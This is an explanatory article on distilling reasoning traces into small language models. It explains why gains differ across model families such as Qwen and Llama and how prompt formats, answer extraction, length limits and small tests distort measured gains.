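# Reasoning distillation across base models: uneven gains and the learnability gap in small students

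## What reasoning distillation is and how a gain is measured

Reasoning distillation trains a language model on reasoning that another model has written. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. A strong model, the teacher, writes out solutions to a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. The full text of its reasoning on one problem, with the answer, is called a trace. A second and usually smaller model, the student, then trains on these traces until its own output resembles them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent example, the set of small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released alongside its reasoning model R1.

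When students of similar size train on the same traces with the same settings, one developer's model can improve a great deal while another's hardly improves at all. Very small students can end up worse than they began, or learn less from a strong teacher's elaborate reasoning than from short, simple solutions, an effect known as the learnability gap. The explanation for both puzzles depends on whether training draws out an ability the student already had or adds a new one.

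### From the teacher's solutions to the student's training

Developers start with problems whose answers are known. The teacher writes one or more solutions to each, a program checks the final answers, and usually only the traces with correct answers go into the training set. Researchers call this rejection sampling. DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem, kept the correct ones, and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was otherwise hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and the company added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. The mathematical samples average about 6,100 tokens, or several pages of text. Some developers also have another model correct the grammar and tidy the steps, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes as common.

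Filtering traces by their final answer keeps those that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Discarding traces with wrong answers is also only a convention. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) reports stronger students from a procedure that uses those traces too.

Traces differ in style as well as in correctness. A short chain of thought proceeds directly to the answer, while a long one includes checking, backtracking and changes of approach. DeepSeek published an example of a long trace for the following problem. Positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the n for which Sₙ is a whole number. The trace starts with a geometric picture, then switches to Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for minimising a quantity under a constraint. The resulting formula, Sₙ = √(n⁴ +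 289), is followed by a comment that this seems too simple and a check of the earlier steps. The trace then factors 289, finds n = 12, and confirms that S₁₂ is 145. A short chain of thought would contain only the formula, the factoring and the answer.

During training the student receives the problem and the trace up to some point, and assigns a probability to the token that the teacher wrote next. An optimisation procedure adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise that probability. The quantity it minimises is the negative log-likelihood of the trace:

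$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the trace, and θ stands for the student's parameters. Training averages this loss over all the traces.

Suppose the teacher wrote three tokens midway through a solution: "Wait", a comma, and "check". The student gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.3. Using natural logarithms, the three loss terms are 3.91, 0.11 and 1.20, which add up to 5.22. Three quarters of this loss comes from "Wait", which this student would hardly ever have written at that point. If training raises the probability of "Wait" to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 2.00 even though the student has learnt no mathematics.

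*HEAL* (2026) writes the same loss as two sums, one over the reasoning and one over the final response. In a trace of several thousand tokens, the reasoning can easily supply most of the terms. The loss falls whenever the student's text comes closer to the teacher's, but neither sum measures whether the student can solve a new problem.

In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the model attempts problems itself, and training strengthens whatever led to success, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to strengthen. Distillation does not require the student to succeed first, because the loss raises the probability of the teacher's tokens however improbable the student found them. In principle, it can add something the student lacked, but the formula does not determine whether it does so in a given case.

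### What the student is before distillation

A student model has already been trained before distillation begins. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a late stage on selected data, often mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been tuned to follow instructions. Further training on requests and replies turns it into an instruct model. Models from one developer that share a generation and most of their pretraining recipe form a family, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Meta's Llama 3. Members of a family differ mainly in size, which is measured in parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion parameters.

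The starting model is the student before distillation, and it can be a base model or an instruct model. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, worked mainly with ten instruct models from the Qwen and Llama families, from 0.5B to 70B. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, used only base models. An instruct model has already been trained to answer questions in the expected form, while a base model may have to learn that from the traces along with the reasoning itself.

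### Gain, and comparisons that do not show one

The gain is the student's score after distillation minus the starting model's score, on the same test and under the same conditions. These conditions include the prompt wording, the maximum answer length, and the methods for choosing tokens and marking answers. Changing any of them can change the score without any training. Li and colleagues, for instance, always chose the most probable token, allowed 16,000 tokens per answer, and marked answers by exact match, with another language model as judge when that failed. Base-model dependence, the first of the two puzzles, is a difference in gain between starting models trained on the same traces with the same recipe.

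Many published comparisons omit the student's score before distillation. Suppose a student scores 30 after training on one teacher's traces and 36 after training on another's. If it started at 25, both sets of traces helped. If it started at 33, the first did harm and the second helped, and if it started at 40, both did harm. The main tables of Li and colleagues, on which the case for the learnability gap rests, compare distilled students only with each other, so they can show which traces suit a small student better but not whether it gained or lost overall.

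Comparisons between model families also leave out the starting scores. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B averaged 77.1 on four mathematics tests after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 28.1. Part of that 49-point gap existed before the training, but nobody can tell how much without the starting scores. DeepSeek used a different comparison, reporting that its small students outperformed the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. When the student started as a base model, that difference mixes the effect of the traces with the effect of instruction training, which the student never had.

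### Accuracy and pass@k

A score can also measure different things. Let pᵢ be the chance that a model solves problem i in a single attempt, on a test of N problems. Accuracy is the average of these chances, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model can expect to solve at least once in k attempts:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

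With k = 1 the two are the same. With large k they can rank two models in opposite orders, as Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, show with a test of three problems:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on problem 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance on problem 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance on problem 3 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| pass@256 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

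In 256 attempts, Model 1 is practically certain to solve each of the first two problems. Its chance of solving the third at least once is 1 − 0.997²⁵⁶, or about 0.54, so its average over the three problems is 0.85. Model 2 is practically certain to solve all three. If Model 2 is the starting model and Model 1 is the student trained from it, training raised accuracy by ten points but reduced the share of attempts that solve the third problem from half to 0.3%.

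Experimenters do not know pᵢ and have to estimate it by sampling. If a model writes n solutions to a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that k solutions, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from k = 1 to 256, because the curve can rise at one end and fall at the other.

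Pass@k can mislead at large k, because any pᵢ above zero, however small, drives it towards 1 as k grows, and a lucky guess counts as much as a derivation. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. A model that picked among those 30 at random would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts. The paper proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a fixed proportion τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an accuracy of 0.5. At large k, the first has a pass@k of nearly 1 and the second stays at 0.5. If τ is 0.8, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 0.5.

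### Elicited and taught

A student's score can rise in at least four ways, which the problem about the numbers that add up to 17 can illustrate. First, the student may already have been finding n = 12 but not putting it where the marking program looks, so training fixed only the answer format. Second, it may have gone from solving the problem three times in a hundred to sixty, which is more frequent use of a solution it could already reach. Third, it may have known the algebra but learnt from the traces to recheck suspicious steps, which is a new procedure. Fourth, it may have first learnt about Lagrange multipliers from the traces, which is new knowledge. Kim and colleagues similarly separate the reasoning patterns in a teacher's responses from the domain knowledge in them, and they use pass@k to test which of the two widens the range of problems a student can solve.

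An elicited ability is one that the starting model already had but seldom used, and that training makes reliable. Better formatting and more frequent use of an existing skill count as elicitation. A taught capability is one that the starting model lacked and acquired from the training data, such as new knowledge or a new procedure. Procedures are hard to classify because a base model may backtrack in its reasoning once in a thousand attempts without any distillation.

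The size of a gain does not show whether training drew out a latent ability or created a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can have the same score before training, and that both kinds of learning can raise the score. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish the two by what a model can practically produce before training. The definition needs the word "practically" because a language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so without it almost no ability would count as new.

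Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold. Kim and colleagues count a problem as within a model's reach if its chance of success exceeds a small number ε, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. Suppose distillation raises Model 1's chance of solving the third problem in the table from 0.003 to 0.9. If ε is 0.001, the problem was already within reach and the training elicited the solution, but if ε is 0.01, it was out of reach and the training taught the solution, even though the model, the traces and the gain are the same. Sampling adds further uncertainty. At the original chance of 0.003, a laboratory that draws 256 attempts has a 54 per cent chance of seeing the problem solved at least once, and 256 failures establish only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of success is below about 0.012.

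Other ways of drawing the line between abilities a model already had and abilities it gained from later training involve a similar choice. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) examines the claim that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later training merely brings it to the surface. It measures the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task using the model's weights. The program may contain training examples, altered parameters or a prompt, so its length measures how much information must be added to the model. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, while models that had been through later training needed far less. The researchers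 found no principled point on this scale at which to say that the ability was already there, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score.

Donoway and colleagues look at the course of training instead. They measure how much generalisable information the student absorbs by adding up its loss on each example when it first sees it, then subtracting the finished student's total loss on the same number of fresh examples. The amount absorbed per example shrinks steadily as the training set grows if training elicits an ability the student already has, but it can rise at first if training teaches a new one, because the student needs several pieces before any of them is useful. Learning the answer format distorts the early part of the curve, so they advise scoring only the answer tokens. In their experiments, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand made a later task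 follow the eliciting pattern instead of the teaching one, and cut the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

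## The same traces given to different model families

If several students train on the same traces, any difference in outcome comes from the students or from how experimenters trained and tested them. Most such comparisons are between Alibaba's Qwen models and another developer's models, and most use the same few mathematics tests. MATH500 contains 500 competition-style problems of mixed difficulty. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each has 30 problems, which are far harder than most of those in MATH500.

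### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek trained six students on R1's output, four from Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters) and two from Llama (8B and 70B). *DeepSeek-R1* reports that about half of the training samples were mathematical and a quarter involved code. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not run reinforcement learning on these students, so their results reflect only the traces and the starting models.

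The Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students are the closest pair in size. DeepSeek reported that the Qwen student scored 55.5 on AIME24 and 92.8 on MATH500, while the Llama student scored 50.4 and 89.1. The differences are small, but the Qwen student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematics, and the Llama student started from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't separate the effect of the developer from the effect of specialisation.

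These are also final scores, not gains. If the mathematics model started well ahead, as seems likely, the Llama student gained more from the traces even though it finished slightly behind.

### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison using 5,000 hard problems, about a third each from MATH, from olympiads, and from the AIME and the easier AMC. Eleven reasoning models each wrote three sets of traces, with one trace per problem in each set, and the researchers kept all the traces, including those with wrong answers. They then trained five base models separately on each set, giving 55 teacher-student pairs with three runs each. The scores below are averages over four tests: AIME24, AIME25, AMC23 and MATH500.

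| Student | R1's traces | Worst of 11 teachers | Best of 11 teachers | Mean of 11 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1 | 54.1 | 77.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 40.2 | 61.9 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 35.2 | 52.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 14.5 | 28.2 | 23.0 |

The students rank in this order, from Qwen3-14B down to Llama-3.1-8B, in the mean-of-three results for all 11 teachers. Llama-3.1-8B scores below Qwen2.5-3B, which has fewer than half as many parameters, and its best score is below Qwen2.5-7B's worst. Neither size nor a lack of teachers from Llama's own family explains this. One teacher, Nemotron-Super, is a modified Llama model, yet its traces leave Llama-3.1-8B 9.3 points behind Qwen2.5-3B, the widest gap between the two under any teacher.

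Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each of the five students. They settled on eight passes through the data for Qwen3-14B and ten for the others, with a higher learning rate for Qwen2.5-3B. This makes the comparison less uniform, but no family did worse merely because the settings suited another one.

The lack of starting scores is a more serious limitation, but a rough substitute exists for the Qwen models. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (supervised fine-tuning, the training used in distillation), Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same four Qwen base models on MATH500 and AIME24 before any distillation. Qwen2.5-3B scored 58.7 on MATH500 and 4.3 on AIME24. After Yang and colleagues trained it on a random mixture of their teachers' traces, it scored 61.2 and 6.7. Qwen3-14B scored 77.8 and 14.7 before the same training, and 88.6 and 59.2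 after.

The two groups formatted their prompts differently, so a difference of two or three points between their results means little. Still, Qwen2.5-3B seems to have gained almost nothing while Qwen3-14B gained a great deal on the harder test. Neither group tested Llama-3.1-8B before distillation, so its gain is unknown.

### Gains on an easier and a harder test

Ren and colleagues also ran their own distillation experiments, training base models on 20,480 mathematical traces from Qwen3-32B, one per problem and all with correct answers. They used the same learning rate and batch size for every student and trained each for eight passes through the data. The table gives the scores before and after training, with the gain in brackets. InternLM comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Granite from IBM and Gemma from Google.

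| Student | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 95.1 (+17.3) | 14.7 → 66.0 (+51.3) |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 90.1 (+13.3) | 12.0 → 47.7 (+35.7) |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 → 80.3 (+26.6) | 1.7 → 16.7 (+15.0) |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 74.5 → 92.9 (+18.4) | 36.3 → 54.7 (+18.4) |
| Gemma3-27B | 26.3 → 89.1 (+62.8) | 0.7 → 39.3 (+38.6) |

Which family gains more depends on the test. InternLM gained nine points more than Qwen3-14B on MATH500, but Qwen3-14B gained more than three times as much as InternLM on AIME24. Among the five students, InternLM had the second-largest gain on MATH500 and the smallest on AIME24, while Qwen3-14B had the fourth-largest on MATH500 and the largest on AIME24.

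A reversal like this can occur even when two students improve by the same amount. A simple model makes the score depend on the difference between the student's skill s and the test's difficulty d:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

Suppose a weaker student starts with a skill of 0 and a stronger one with 2, and distillation adds 2 to each. On an easy test, with d = 0, the weaker student's score rises from 50 to 88 per cent and the stronger one's from 88 to 98. On a hard test, with d = 4, the weaker student's score rises from 2 to 12 per cent and the stronger one's from 12 to 50. The stronger student's score has little room to rise on the easy test, which is a ceiling effect. The weaker student's score rises little on the hard test because nearly all the problems remain too difficult for it, which is a floor effect.

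Gains can be measured on other scales, but the comparison depends on which one is used. Training removed 78 per cent of Qwen3-14B's errors on MATH500 and 60 per cent on AIME24, against 57 and 15 per cent for InternLM. The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) rose 5.5-fold for Qwen3-14B and 3.5-fold for InternLM on MATH500, but roughly 11-fold for both on AIME24. InternLM's increase in odds on AIME24 is sensitive to a few answers, however. Its starting score of 1.7 corresponds to 5 correct answers in 300 attempts, and if it had started with 10, the increase would have been about 6-fold.

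Comparing InternLM's final scores with Qwen3-14B's starting scores avoids the choice of scale. After distillation on 20,480 traces, InternLM, the larger model, scored 80.3 on MATH500 and 16.7 on AIME24, close to the 77.8 and 14.7 that Qwen3-14B scored after pretraining alone. InternLM's final score was also close to Qwen3-14B's starting score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning (61.5 against 61.8), but it remained more than 11 points behind in programming.

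Ren and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to differences in the knowledge and internal representations that the models acquired in pretraining and mid-training. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate pretraining. The families also differ in size, age and architecture, and the teacher belongs to the same family as the Qwen3 students, which could favour them. Even if pretraining is the cause, it could have helped in two ways. Qwen3-14B may already have been able to solve hard problems but rarely did so, in which case the traces elicited an existing ability. Or it may have had the mathematical background to learn new methods quickly, in which case the traces taught it those methods. Both explanations predict a large gain on AIME24.

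Granite and Qwen3-8B are the best-matched pair, since they are the same size and had similar starting scores on MATH500. Granite finished higher on both MATH500 and AIME24, but it gained only half as much as Qwen on AIME24 because it started at 36.3 and Qwen started at 12.0. Which model ranks higher on AIME24 therefore depends on whether they are ranked by final score or by gain.

The comparison between Granite and Qwen3-14B also depends on when training stops. After one pass through the data, Granite had gained 0.2 points on MATH500 and lost 16.3 on AIME24, while Qwen3-14B had gained about 13 points on MATH500 and 34 on AIME24. Stopping there would have suggested that the traces helped Qwen and harmed Granite, but after eight passes both had gained substantially.

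### Qwen and Llama with two sets of traces

In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether a teacher's traces work equally well for students from its own model family and students from another. They collected traces for the same 6,000 problems from R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen family, and kept only the traces with correct answers.

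| Student | MATH500, QwQ's traces | MATH500, R1's traces | AIME24, QwQ's traces | AIME24, R1's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.7 | 84.4 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.3 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.9 | 91.8 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9 | 53.3 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

The scores in the table give little support to the researchers' conclusion that QwQ's traces work much less well outside the Qwen family and that R1's transfer better between families. Llama-3.1-8B trails Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.8 points with QwQ's traces and by 31.1 with R1's, and on AIME24 by 3.4 and 11.7. R1's traces produced better Llama students than QwQ's did, but they improved the small Qwen student even more. That Qwen student, like the one in DeepSeek's comparison, began as a mathematics model.

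Another experiment in the same paper better supports the idea that QwQ's traces suit Qwen students. It includes starting scores on MATH500, although the paper does not say how the researchers obtained them. Training on QwQ's traces raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 80 to 85.3 but lowered the far larger Llama-3.1-70B's from 68.0 to 65.3.

Part of Llama's drop in score seems to come from repetition in the traces. Luo and colleagues used a language model to divide each trace into the restatement of the problem, the approaches tried, the checks and the conclusion. They then grouped similar approaches, deleted the repeats and smoothed the transitions. Training on these shortened traces brought Llama-3.1-70B to 69.7, slightly above its starting score, and cut its average answer on MATH500 from about 12,700 tokens to 2,900. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 85.3 to 87.7, but its answers hardly changed in length.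 It had evidently learnt from the repetitive traces without becoming nearly as repetitive. When the researchers also deleted mistaken approaches, scores fell to 62.8 for Llama-3.1-70B and 84.5 for Qwen2.5-14B.

Training on R1's traces raised Qwen2.5-14B's MATH500 score from 80 to 91.7, a gain of 11.7 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 51.9 to 61.7, a gain of 9.8. By these figures, the two models improved by similar amounts, and almost all of the 30-point gap between their final scores existed before training. But the main results give Llama-3.1-8B a score of 53.3 after training on R1's traces, which would reduce its gain to 1.4 points. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

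### Whether more traces close the gap

Llama's poor results with 5,000 or 6,000 traces are hard to reconcile with its strong result in DeepSeek's much larger experiment. More data might narrow the difference between families, and Yang and colleagues report two sets of runs that allow a partial test. The first used one trace for each of their 5,000 problems, chosen at random from the 11 teachers' traces. The second used one trace from every teacher for every problem, 55,000 in total. Both sets cover the same problems and the same mixture of teachers.

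| Student | 5,000 traces | 55,000 traces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 72.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 58.9 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 54.2 | +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 35.3 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 41.5 | +19.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B benefited most from the extra traces. The gap between it and Qwen2.5-7B fell by almost half, from 23.6 points to 12.7, and it overtook Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's last place in the grid of 11 teachers therefore applies to training on 5,000 traces, not to distillation in general.

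Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama needed more data because it had seen less reasoning in its earlier training. However, the amount of data a student needs does not reliably show whether the traces taught it something new or drew out an existing ability. Learning something new would explain why a student keeps improving as traces accumulate, but the student might also need many examples merely to adopt an unfamiliar style consistently. If a student does well after a few thousand traces, it may already have had the ability, or it may have been prepared well enough to learn a new method from a few examples. Besides more text, the larger set gives each student several solutions to the same problem and, unless the researchers reduced the number of passes, more updates.

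DeepSeek's result appears to continue the trend. The Qwen student beat the Llama student on AIME24 by 15.8 points with Yang and colleagues' 5,000 random traces (18.3 against 2.5), by 11.7 with Luo and colleagues' 6,000 traces from R1, and by 5.1 with DeepSeek's 800,000. But the three experiments also used different problems, teachers and training settings. Yang and colleagues' Qwen student was a general model, while the other two groups used the mathematics version, and DeepSeek's set includes code and general tasks. Any of these differences could change the gap, even if the number of traces had no effect.

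The gap on MATH500 shrinks from 32.0 points in Yang and colleagues' random mixture to 3.7 in DeepSeek's, but this result is even less informative because the Qwen student's score of 92.8 leaves hardly any room for a large lead. AIME24 is more informative at this scale because its scores of 50 and 55 are far from both 0 and 100.

If Llama starts behind Qwen and finishes close to it, Llama has gained more. Gains would then still depend on the base model at 800,000 traces, but in the opposite direction. An experiment to settle this would have to train the same two students on nested samples of one collection, say 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 traces, with settings tuned at each size and the same tests before and after training.

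### How prompts, marking and small tests distort a gain

Using the same test before and after distillation can still favour the distilled model. The student has been trained on the prompt format and has learnt to put its answer where the marking program can find it. The starting model, especially if it is a base model, has often done neither. Formatting problems then lower the score before distillation more than the score after it, which inflates the measured gain.

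The prompt template can distort comparisons between model families. A template surrounds the question with instructions and with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math base models solved more problems when given the bare question than when given it in a chat template. If such a model scores 60 without the template, 40 with it, and 85 with it after distillation, an experimenter who uses the template throughout will report a gain of 45 points, but 20 of those points only recover what the model lost to the template. A family that loses little to the template would seem to gain less from the same traces.

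Answer extraction can have a similar effect, which is easier to detect on multiple-choice tests because the expected score from guessing is known. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Ren and colleagues report that Gemma3-27B scored 8.2 before distillation. Unless the model chose worse than chance, the program can have extracted a letter from no more than about a third of its answers. Its starting score on MATH500 is suspect for the same reason. That score rose from 26.3 to 65.3 in the first 20 of 640 training updates, while Qwen3-14B's and Granite's scores fell. Some of Gemma's 62.8-point gain, the largest in the comparison, therefore probably comes from better formatting.

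Ren and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate formatting from reasoning for Qwen3-14B and InternLM. They deleted the exploratory reasoning from each trace and trained the students only on the tidy solution and answer at the end. A student can learn the expected format from these shortened traces, along with whatever the solutions teach.

On MATH500, the shortened traces raised Qwen3-14B from 77.8 to 82.4 and InternLM from 53.7 to 57.9, a small part of the gain from the full traces. On GPQA-Diamond, InternLM started at 20.9, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 35.7 with the shortened traces and 41.4 with the full ones. Qwen3-14B rose from 44.1 to 48.3 with the shortened traces and 63.3 with the full ones. The total gains are almost equal, at 20.5 points for InternLM and 19.2 for Qwen, but the exploratory reasoning accounts for 5.7 points of InternLM's gain and 15.0 of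 Qwen's.

The limit on answer length can distort a model's score before or after distillation. Ren and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. Before distillation, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 29,200 tokens on MATH500 and scored 3.9, while Qwen2.5-3B averaged 1,300 and scored 58.7. The smaller model was apparently failing to stop, so its starting score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Distillation raised its score to 38.0. This gain of 34.1 points is about twice that of Qwen3-14B, but much of it may come from learning to finish an answer.

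After distillation, a limit on output length can instead hide an improvement. Luo and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B, trained on R1's traces, averaged about 29,200 tokens on AIME24 and 16,600 on GSM8K, a test of simple arithmetic word problems, where it answered 93 per cent correctly. On these easy problems, the student probably kept writing after it had found the answer. On a harder problem, it may reach the limit before it finds one.

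Finally, the AIME is a very small test, with each problem worth 3.3 points. If the N problems on a test are a random sample of those that it might have contained, the standard error of a score s (as a fraction) is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

A score of 50 per cent has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points on a test of 30 problems and 2.2 points on a test of 500. Making more attempts at each problem reduces the error from sampling answers, but not the error from having so few problems. Some of the error cancels when comparing two students on the same test, because both face the same easy and hard problems.

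Scores also vary between training runs. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B three times with different random seeds, and the final scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME24 and 0.2 on MATH500. The 36-point difference between the AIME24 gains of Qwen3-14B and InternLM is far larger than this variation could explain. Luo and colleagues' paper gives two AIME24 scores for Llama-3.1-8B after training on R1's traces, 13.3 and 6.7, a difference of two problems.

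## What the families learned before distillation

Llama and Qwen models differ in developer, age, architecture and pretraining data, so the difference in their gains could have several causes. Pretraining is the obvious candidate. The comparisons relevant to it range from ones that control for only a few of the other differences to ones that control for nearly all of them.

### General and mathematical versions of one model

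Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in general and mathematics versions of the same size. Li and colleagues found a smaller learnability gap in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than in the general Qwen2.5-1.5B, which means that learning from long traces and strong teachers instead of simpler traces put the mathematics student at less of a disadvantage. Size cannot explain this difference between the two models.

This fits the idea that a student needs a certain amount of mathematics to follow an elaborate trace. But a smaller learnability gap does not mean a larger gain. Suppose the mathematics student starts at 60 and scores 64 after simple traces and 62 after elaborate ones, while the general student starts at 25 and scores 43 and 35. The mathematics student has the smaller gap, 2 points against 8, but the general student gains more from either set of traces. Alibaba's extra training on mathematics may also have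 changed several things at once, including the student's knowledge, its familiarity with worked solutions and the number of test questions it had memorised.

### A Mistral model that predates reasoning models

Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, chose two 12B base models as students. Mistral-Nemo's pretraining could not have included reasoning traces, because Mistral released the model in July 2024, before reasoning models appeared. The other student, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, had traces from R1 in its mid-training data.

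The researchers collected one trace from R1 and one from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for each of 300,000 mathematics problems. They kept the 242,000 problems that both models solved. R1's traces averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. The researchers then trained each student on each teacher's traces separately, for 3,000 updates. The table gives the students' pass@8 scores.

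| Student | Test | gpt-oss's traces | R1's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME25 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano | AIME25 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | MATH500 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano | MATH500 | 98.0 | 99.0 |

On AIME25, the Nemotron student solved 25 of the 30 problems with either teacher, while the Mistral student solved nine with one and seven with the other. The paper gives no scores from before the training, so it is impossible to say which student gained more.

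Nemotron may have gained little from training on R1's traces. Its loss on them started very low and stayed roughly constant, so it could predict R1's text almost as well before the training as after it. Much of its final score probably came from mid-training. If so, Mistral-Nemo could have gained more from the traces than Nemotron did and still scored 60 points lower.

Nemotron's loss on gpt-oss's traces started much higher and fell gradually. It adopted the new style, and its answers on AIME25 averaged about 8,000 tokens, against 20,000 after training on R1's traces, but it solved the same number of problems. Its lead over Mistral-Nemo was almost as large with gpt-oss, whose style was new to it, as with R1, so earlier exposure to the teacher's style can't be the only cause.

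The two models still differ in far more than their exposure to traces. NVIDIA's model is a year newer, has a different architecture and was trained on a different general corpus. It is also the only one of the two whose training data could have included the 2025 AIME problems, because it came out after the exam.

### Pretraining with and without reasoning data

To isolate the effect of pretraining data, somebody has to pretrain the students. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, did this with four 8B models, all with the same architecture and each trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. One model's pretraining contained no dedicated reasoning data. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from sets of questions with reasoned answers:

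- a small, high-quality set of 1.2 million examples, with long traces from strong teachers
- a large, diverse set of 336 billion tokens, of uneven quality
- both sets combined

The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small, high-quality set. They also gave the model without reasoning data twice as much fine-tuning, to see whether it could catch up. Each score below is an average over several tests in that subject, except for code and instruction-following, which have one test each.

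| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| None | Doubled | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality | Standard | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 | 34.1 | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse | Standard | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Both | Standard | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

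Even with doubled fine-tuning, the model pretrained without reasoning data did not catch up. It averaged 34.0, which is 3.3 points below the weakest of the models pretrained on reasoning data and 17 below the strongest. The paper reports a 7.4-point gain from doubling, but it measures this from a score of 26.6 that seems to be an average over three fine-tuning sets. Measured from the model's 29.9 on the high-quality set, the gain is 4.1 points.

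The weakest of the three rivals is the most informative because it was trained on the same small set in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Three quarters of its lead over the model with doubled fine-tuning comes from the code test. It was only 2.5 points ahead in mathematics and slightly behind in science. In mathematics, then, early exposure to this set gave little benefit beyond what extra fine-tuning could provide. The models that had also been trained on the diverse set led by 13 to 17 points in mathematics, and the model with doubled fine-tuning was never trained on that set.

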